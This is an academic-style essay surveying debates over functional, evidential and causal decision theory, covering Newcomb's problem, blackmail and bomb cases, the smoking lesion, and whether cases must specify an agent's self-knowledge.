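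She might also be a simulation that the blackmailer is running to find out how she would respond. If the simulation is accurate and she is a known refuser, this is by far the most likely explanation, because he would almost never threaten the real agent. Refusing is then the better choice even under CDT, provided that she cares what happens to the real agent. If she paid in the simulation, the blackmailer would threaten the real agent, who would refuse and lose $1,000,000. But a known payer should think that she is as likely to be real as simulated. Refusing would save the real agent $1,000 if she is the simulation and lose $999,000 if she isn't, so under CDT she should pay. Either disposition can therefore support itself under CDT, even when the agent knows she might be a simulation.

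### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz (2018) reduces the blackmailer's demand to $1. The victim faces ruin if she doesn't pay. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and she knows that she will never be in such a position again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

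Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that FDT's followers do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT's followers do better only if the comparison also includes those who never receive the threat. Schwarz accepts that this may be the right comparison for an engineer building an agent, but not for the agent deciding what to do.

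One reply, which a commenter passed on to Schwarz, is that the agent receiving the threat might be only hypothetical, and that her decision settles whether she is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. The original reply has some force if the blackmailer runs simulations, since the agent could be one of them. If he has only studied the agent's past, she must be the real agent, and his occasional errors guarantee that some real agents who refuse will face ruin.

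Schwarz also questions what FDT assumes about self-knowledge. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent remains certain that she follows FDT while supposing that it recommends something it doesn't, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes the other choice. Such agents are possible, so this supposition involves no contradiction, and a blackmailer studying one would have forecast differently. This looks like a simpler way to handle threats, but it requires letting her imagine that she doesn't follow FDT.

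The two suppositions have different consequences when other people follow the same theory. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT advises him to have them. People in his position who follow CDT have much better lives. If he supposed only that *he* was disposed to remain childless, his father's choice would not change, and the argument for having children would disappear.

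A commenter objected that if everyone in the family had always faced this choice, there would still have to be a first ancestor with no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection to be probable, not certain, and that he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT does better there. The objection shows that the story can't extend back forever, but the story requires only a father and a son.

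Schwarz would build resistance to blackmail into an agent's preferences. An agent who is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying him will refuse even if she follows CDT. Unlike a refuser who wants only to keep her money, she doesn't have to act against her preferences when a mistaken threat arrives. This solution wouldn't make her take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

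### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a starker case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her, intending to put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

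FDT recommends Left. If the agent's procedure selected Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty, and she would save $100. Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing 10^26 dollars. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should respect. It requires an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring to choose the act with the best result.

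Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that anyone who states a decision problem should also have in mind how agents come to face it. An agent who takes Left will almost never see a bomb, so objecting on behalf of the rare one who does is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. The comparison is a fair defence of the policy, but this agent can still avoid the bomb, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take her money back.

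The note would also undermine her belief that she is someone who takes Left. Suppose she had put her chance of taking Right at only one in a million. That is still a million trillion times the predictor's failure rate, so after reading the note she should be practically certain that she will take Right. She could still expect to take Left only if she had put her chance of taking Right below the predictor's failure rate.

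Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the real agent can sensibly take Left when it is empty and Right when she sees a bomb, and UDT recommends the same. If it saw a bomb, an agent who also sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she might choose Right, reasoning that Left will kill her if she is real and that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to people, but not for designing AI systems.

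MacAskill's other objections concern which predictions FDT should count. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Because this predictor isn't running anything like the agent's procedure, FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, although many people find one-boxing just as attractive in this case. He also argues that no sharp line separates a lesion from a very simple predictor, and that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret their outputs. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing something different, or its makers might use the sign to mean "positive".

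Demski is content to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He also notes that every theory's advice switches abruptly when two options are nearly equal in value. He thinks facts about which computations are running matter anyway, for instance in deciding whether an organism is suffering, but he accepts that FDT needs an account of these facts and doesn't have one.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the critics overlook an assumption of these cases, that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. This is a reasonable answer to someone who treats the forecast as a coincidence. It doesn't answer Schwarz or the critic who raises the bomb case, since both can grant that the forecast depended on the agent's procedure and still deny that this matters once she knows the outcome.

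### Choosing a policy before the letter

Much of this disagreement disappears if the agent chooses how she will respond before anyone forecasts it. As Demski observed about the robots, an EDT agent does well in XOR blackmail if it can choose early. Before the letter comes, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so EDT values paying at −$100,900 and refusing at −$100,000, and recommends refusing by the same $900 margin as FDT. In ordinary blackmail, CDT also recommends a policy of refusing, because adopting it will influence the forecast. If the blackmailer has made his forecast but hasn't yet acted on it, CDT no longer counts the policy as preventing the threat, while EDT still treats it as evidence that no threat is coming.

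The agent's disposition is evidence about termites only once she has the letter. Before then, she needs to know whether she will keep to her policy. If she resolves to refuse but will consult EDT again when the letter arrives, she will pay, and a competent predictor will foresee this. An occasional lapse is much less serious. If she has a 1% chance of giving in and the predictor foresees it, XOR blackmail costs her an extra $9 on average.

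In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, Parfit's hitchhiker, this kind of self-knowledge harms the agent. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. He can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is safe, both EDT and CDT recommend keeping the money. A follower of either theory who knows this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her to die. If she had never thought about what she would do in the city, she might have made the promise sincerely and survived.

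Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a version of CDT in which the agent chooses policies and doesn't update on some of what she observes. Barnett counts this as a virtue when the agent has to give reliable assurances, because reaching the city then gives her no reason to break her word. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar theory, cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anyone made any predictions.

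An agent who chooses her policy in advance can still respond to anything she later learns about herself. MacAskill worried that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to keep choosing avocado after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, judged in advance, is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer. Choosing a policy in advance differs from choosing afterwards only when what she would do in one situation affects what happens to her in others, as it does when somebody is predicting her.

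MacAskill would evaluate the disposition and the act separately. On his "global" version of CDT, a disposition to refuse blackmail can be right, while paying is the right act for someone who has received a threat. Each verdict is defensible, but an agent can't act on both. If she knows that she will pay whenever paying is the right act, she doesn't have the disposition to refuse, and a blackmailer who understands her will send the threat.

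## Whether a case must state what the agent knows about itself

MacAskill gave his bomb-planting predictor an exact failure rate, but Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem doesn't include one. The agent knows that the predictor has often been right and has never, as far as she knows, been wrong about her, so she believes that it will "almost certainly" be right about this choice too. Isaac Levi objected in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) that this information isn't enough to settle what EDT recommends.

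### What "usually right" leaves open

Applying EDT requires the probability that the forecast is right if the agent takes one box and the probability that it is right if she takes both. A predictor's overall success rate is an average of these two probabilities, weighted by how many people make each choice. As Neal explains Levi's argument, the average can be high even when one of the probabilities is low.

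Suppose 90% of people take both boxes, and the predictor simply forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 90% of the time and never right about a one-boxer. Other predictors could have the same 90% record with the same population:

| Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 94.4% | $500,000 | $56,556 |
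| 90% | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | 88.9% | $1,000,000 | $112,111 |

Levi is right that the record alone doesn't determine EDT's advice, but his example is fragile. In this population, EDT recommends one box if the predictor recognises more than about one in 890 one-boxers.

The same gap can exist in a single agent's beliefs. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will take both boxes and certain that the predictor has forecast this. She is then 99% sure that the predictor is right about her, which fits Nozick's wording, but her confidence comes from what she knows about herself, not from any skill of the predictor's. Under EDT, she should take both boxes.

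Neal answers that the story is naturally read as requiring the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, because this measure of its skill does not depend on how many people choose each way. Most writers have surely had this reading in mind. But it specifies only the predictor's record with people in general, so Neal adds a separate condition on what participants know.

An author can supply the missing information in one sentence. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow describes an evil genius who has already given the agent a cheque in an envelope. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted that the agent would pay her £1,000, and for £1,000 otherwise. Gallow specifies that the agent is 60% sure the prediction is correct given that they pay, and also 60% sure given that they don't. Under EDT, paying is then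 worth £599,400 and keeping the money is worth £400,600.

### One story or two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the story is incomplete in a deeper way. They describe two players, Fearful and Realist, who each understand it as a different game.

Fearful thinks the predictor controls how the forecast depends on the choice, P(forecast | choice), while the player controls only how likely she is to make each choice. If the predictor is accurate, Fearful should take one box. Realist thinks the predictor controls how likely each forecast is, and that a free player can choose independently of the forecast. Realist should therefore take both boxes.

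These assumptions conflict. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about each choice and the player is equally likely to make either. The chance that she takes both boxes is then 90% if the forecast is "both" and 10% if it is "one". Her choice isn't independent of the forecast, so she can't be playing Realist's game. The two sets of assumptions are compatible only if she is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox disappears once we specify which game she is playing.

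Neal replies that Realist's reading leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. This reply is convincing because two-boxers don't need Realist's reading. Causal decision theorists accept the correlation between act and prediction but don't use it to value acts, so specifying the probabilities doesn't end the dispute.

Whether the agent thinks her choice is predictable matters under EDT. Reuben Stern, a contributor to the 2018 collection, suggests that the whole debate may depend on this. As Gallow explains, if the agent believes she has some way of choosing that the genius can't foresee, then under EDT she should use it to keep the £1,000. Under CDT, she should keep the money whether or not she is predictable. A story that omits whether she thinks she is predictable therefore gives enough detail to apply CDT but not EDT.

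### Joyce's conditions

In the same collection, Joyce lists five conditions for a Newcomb problem. Gallow gives the first two, and Neal matches the others with conditions of his own. Together they come to roughly this:

1. Each act has a corresponding earlier brain state, and the agent is certain that she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state.
2. She believes that the prediction is correlated with her earlier brain state.
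3. The predictor fills the boxes before she chooses, and nothing can change their contents afterwards.
4. The predictor is reliable about people who make either choice, and nothing else she knows makes it less reliable about her.
5. She is free to deliberate and may change her mind.

The agent must therefore know that an earlier brain state settled her choice, but not know which state it was. This requirement goes well beyond the usual story. Neal thinks the reference to brain states is too restrictive, since a predictor might use something else, such as a person's education.

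Under these conditions, Stern's unpredictable agent isn't facing a Newcomb problem. Neither is an agent who accepts Huw Price and Yang Liu's proposal, also in the collection, that paying the genius should count as causing her earlier prediction. Gallow observes that the contributors use "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently, so some of those who disagree are discussing different decisions.

The fifth condition excludes a view that Spohn adopted decades after his argument against act probabilities. He now thinks that an agent who deliberates in front of the boxes is finding out what she had already decided. On this view, her real decision came before the prediction and could influence it, so even CDT recommends one box. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. So the usual two-boxer claim that CDT recommends both boxes depends on what the agent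 believes about her own deliberation, as well as on when the predictor filled the boxes.

### How the predictor manages it

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, took a different approach and asked how the predictor could have become so accurate. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* sets out his answers, which lead to different advice:

| Why the predictor is right | Mackie's advice |
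|---|---|
| It removes the money through a trapdoor if the player takes both boxes | Take one box |
| Her choice affects the past, or it learns from her earlier rounds | Take one box |
| It reads her character infallibly, but she could shape her character beforehand | Become a one-boxer |
| It hypnotises her into making the choice it forecast | Both boxes would be better, but she isn't free to take them |
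| It has an infallible psychology, and her character is already fixed | Advice is pointless |
| It has been lucky, or uses hypnosis or psychology that she might escape | Take both boxes |

Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that people naturally take the story to require. Some of the mechanisms let the player causally influence the money, and others leave her no real choice.

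The last row is a problem for this conclusion. A predictor who uses good but fallible psychology leaves the player free and gives her no influence over the box, which seems to be enough for the story if the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Mackie thinks the player should take both boxes in that case, but a one-boxer will disagree as long as the choice remains good evidence about the money. Mackie's list can show that the problem is badly posed only if the reader already accepts his causal way of assessing each row.

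Mackie adds that in the last row a player would find it much harder to take both boxes if the money were there. A player who noticed this difficulty would have a tickle. The mechanism therefore partly determines what she can learn about herself.

### Should the description include self-knowledge?

One response is that the description of a case must state what the agent knows about herself. The smoking lesion supports this most directly. A smoker who has noticed her craving and one who hasn't can both fit the same published story, yet EDT implies opposite choices for them. The story can't count for or against EDT until someone specifies which smoker it describes.

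*Decision Theory is multifaceted* supports this response with an example. A perfect predictor writes "M" or "N" on paper to show which of two options someone will choose, then hands her the paper. Nothing seems to stop her from reading it and choosing the other option. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see the forecast, but she may treat the course of her deliberation as evidence of what she will do, and therefore of what the predictor forecast. It isn't obvious how much of this evidence she can have before she is effectively in the same position as someone who has read the forecast. The answer depends on how the predictor works and what she can observe about herself, neither of which the usual story specifies.

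It is hard to know where to stop, since everything the agent knows belongs to her background information. Maitzen and Wilson think that Newcomb's problem generates a vicious regress even without such details. They argue that the agent must believe the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take in her present circumstances. Those circumstances include her belief about the forecast, so describing that belief requires describing the circumstances again, and so on.

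This regress looks avoidable. An agent can think of "this choice, here and now" without listing everything true of her situation, just as she can refer to the room she is in without listing its contents. A description can also leave out any self-knowledge that wouldn't change a theory's advice. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice doesn't depend on self-knowledge, because two-boxing is dominant. EDT's advice there does, and so does CDT's in the Psychopath Button. It is reasonable to require a case to state the facts on which the disputed advice depends, but not the agent's whole biography.

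### Stipulating the probabilities instead

A shorter method, suggested by Gallow's evil genius case, is to state how likely the agent thinks each state is, given each act. What she knows about herself affects EDT's advice only through these probabilities and her utilities, so a case that states both gives enough information to apply EDT. Neal notes that Eells had already distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the person who is deciding. The stated probabilities must be beliefs about the person who is deciding.

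These figures aren't always enough for the other theories. In the Psychopath Button, CDT gives no verdict until the case also states how likely Paul thinks he is to press the button. FDT requires information about what depends on the output of the agent's procedure. Probabilities don't provide this, so FDT can treat the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem differently even if their probabilities and payoffs are identical.

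A storyteller might also stipulate probabilities that the agent has no good reason to hold. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational agent could have the probabilities it requires. To meet this challenge, Neal designed the predictor that sorts people into categories, and it largely succeeds. The challenge is still fair, because a storyteller who gives the agent a telling piece of self-knowledge can't simply declare that it makes no difference.

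*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends EDT by arguing that it seems to give the wrong answer about smoking only because readers know facts that the problem doesn't state. Sixty years ago, a hidden factor might have led people both to smoke and to get cancer, or it might have led them to smoke while protecting them from cancer. Someone with no evidence either way would have been prudent not to smoke. That seems right about a person sixty years ago, but the smoking lesion problem explicitly says that smoking is harmless, and the agent's knowledge of this is part of the case rather than something readers add.

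### Agents who could not exist

Bermúdez thinks that realistic examples fail because their agents know too much. In a passage quoted in *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), he says that a Newcomb problem must be a dilemma for the agent, not just for an observer. She must be able to work out both recommendations, so she has to know her probabilities, her utilities and that she maximises expected utility. A smoker who knows this much already knows that she likes the idea of smoking (the "tickle"). On this view, a smoker can't face the dilemma without the tickle, but having it removes the conflict.

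This is a good reply to anyone who gives the smoker a utility table and denies that she knows what is in it, but it works less well for Newcomb's problem. All the participants want the money, so their utilities don't distinguish those who will take one box from those who will take two. The predictor may be responding to something none of them can find in a list of their own probabilities and utilities.

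Calvinists are another difficult example for Bermúdez. They believe that God decided long ago who would go to heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the chosen. According to Gallow, Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that these are Newcomb problems, because in realistic cases an agent can gather the readily available evidence first. But it is hard to see what evidence a Calvinist could gather beforehand that would be as informative as whether she gives in to temptation.

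thiagovscoelho goes further and argues that nobody can rationally believe she is in Newcomb's problem. She would have to know that her choice will probably match the forecast without relying on any evidence about which choice she will make. That knowledge could come only from a law connecting the causes of the forecast with the causes of her choice. If the law leaves no role for deliberation, she isn't making a decision. If deliberation does play a role, he says, she can't know in advance that the two will match.

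The last step doesn't follow. Altair's observer expects the two calculators to agree even though she doesn't know the answer yet. Similarly, if the predictor has a good record with people who deliberated freely, the agent can expect, while still deliberating, that it has predicted her decision correctly.

A better argument for dismissing these cases starts from Neal's point that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice. An agent who knew that she and everyone else were perfectly rational, and knew what rationality required, could work out the forecast before choosing. Newcomb's problem therefore needs participants who aren't all perfectly rational, much as the smoking lesion needs people who don't all follow EDT with the same beliefs and desires.

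But such cases may still test something. A person can reason well without knowing how well she reasons or what the right answer will turn out to be, and Lewis thought decision theory should guide people who fall short of the ideal in these ways. Dismissing the cases would also deprive one-boxers of their best argument against CDT, because they could no longer point to all the millionaires who took one box.

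### A test only for agents who lack the evidence

A more moderate view is that each case tests the theories only for agents with the ignorance it describes. Ahmed comes close to this view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he writes that anyone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everybody else who faces it. In his introduction to the 2018 collection, he presents the tickle defence as showing that a smoker who already knows about her urge isn't facing a Newcomb problem. He then questions whether people know their own motives, since unconscious desires can move them too.

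On this view, the smoking lesion is a fair test of EDT for someone who can't tell whether she has the craving, but it has no bearing on what EDT advises anyone who can. This is the most attractive of these positions because it makes the argument precise without declaring any agent impossible or sorting the cases by their causal structure. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* does sort them that way, and concludes that the two theories, properly qualified, diverge only on standard Newcomb problems and not on examples with common causes. But Newcomb's problem may itself involve a common cause. The philosopher Simon Burgess, for instance, analyses it as one in which something like an earlier brain state produces both the choice and the forecast.

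Readers may not be judging the agent that the case describes. Someone who thinks it obvious that the smoker should smoke has probably imagined wanting a cigarette, and for that smoker EDT also recommends smoking. The judgement counts against EDT only if readers imagine a person who can't tell whether she feels any craving, and probably few do. Surveys have the same weakness. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, but the figures don't show what respondents assumed the agent knew about herself.

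Critics can still object, without relying on such judgements, that EDT recommends abstaining to a smoker who knows it would recommend smoking no matter what she learned by introspection.

### Choosing the details to get the verdict

Each side can fill in the missing details in whatever way helps it. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* imagines a lesion that makes people like smoking, weakens their resistance to it and encourages them to rationalise it. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence of the lesion even for someone who knew her own preferences, and the commenter thinks she should abstain. Another reader can suppose that the lesion produces only a noticeable craving, in which case EDT recommends smoking. Both versions fit the original story. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* informally conjectures that whenever someone believes EDT or CDT gets a problem wrong,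 some book or paper either gives a version of that theory that reaches her preferred answer or argues that her answer is wrong.

*How to not do decision theory backwards* uses an example to explain what is wrong with this approach. A friend plays a new dice game at a casino because playing seems intuitively right. He can't work out the odds, so he assigns a high probability to winning and then cites the expected value as his reason for playing. Someone makes the same mistake if she adds a craving to the smoker's case only because EDT will then recommend smoking. Her description of the agent was supposed to support the verdict, but she chose it to get that verdict.

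According to the essay, a strong intuition about what to do may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but such an intuition is weak evidence where people get little feedback on whether their intuitions are reliable. Newcomb's problem is an extreme example, because even if someone staged it and counted the winnings, one-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree about what the count showed.

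Adding details to a case doesn't always beg the question. Neal requires that nothing else a participant knows should change the predictor's accuracy, so that EDT and CDT disagree, and this requirement doesn't favour either side. Spohn's claim that deliberation reveals an earlier decision does favour one-boxing, but he argues for it as an account of deliberation, so a critic can reject it without first deciding how many boxes to take.

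EDT's defenders have filled the same gap in different ways. Eells assumed that self-knowledge screens off the choice from the forecast in Newcomb's problem, while Ahmed accepts such screening off only in realistic medical cases. Ahmed begs the question unless he can explain this difference without appealing to the verdicts. His point about undetectable similarities in how people reason begins to explain it, but whether that point applies to a given predictor depends on what the predictor examines, which the standard story leaves out.
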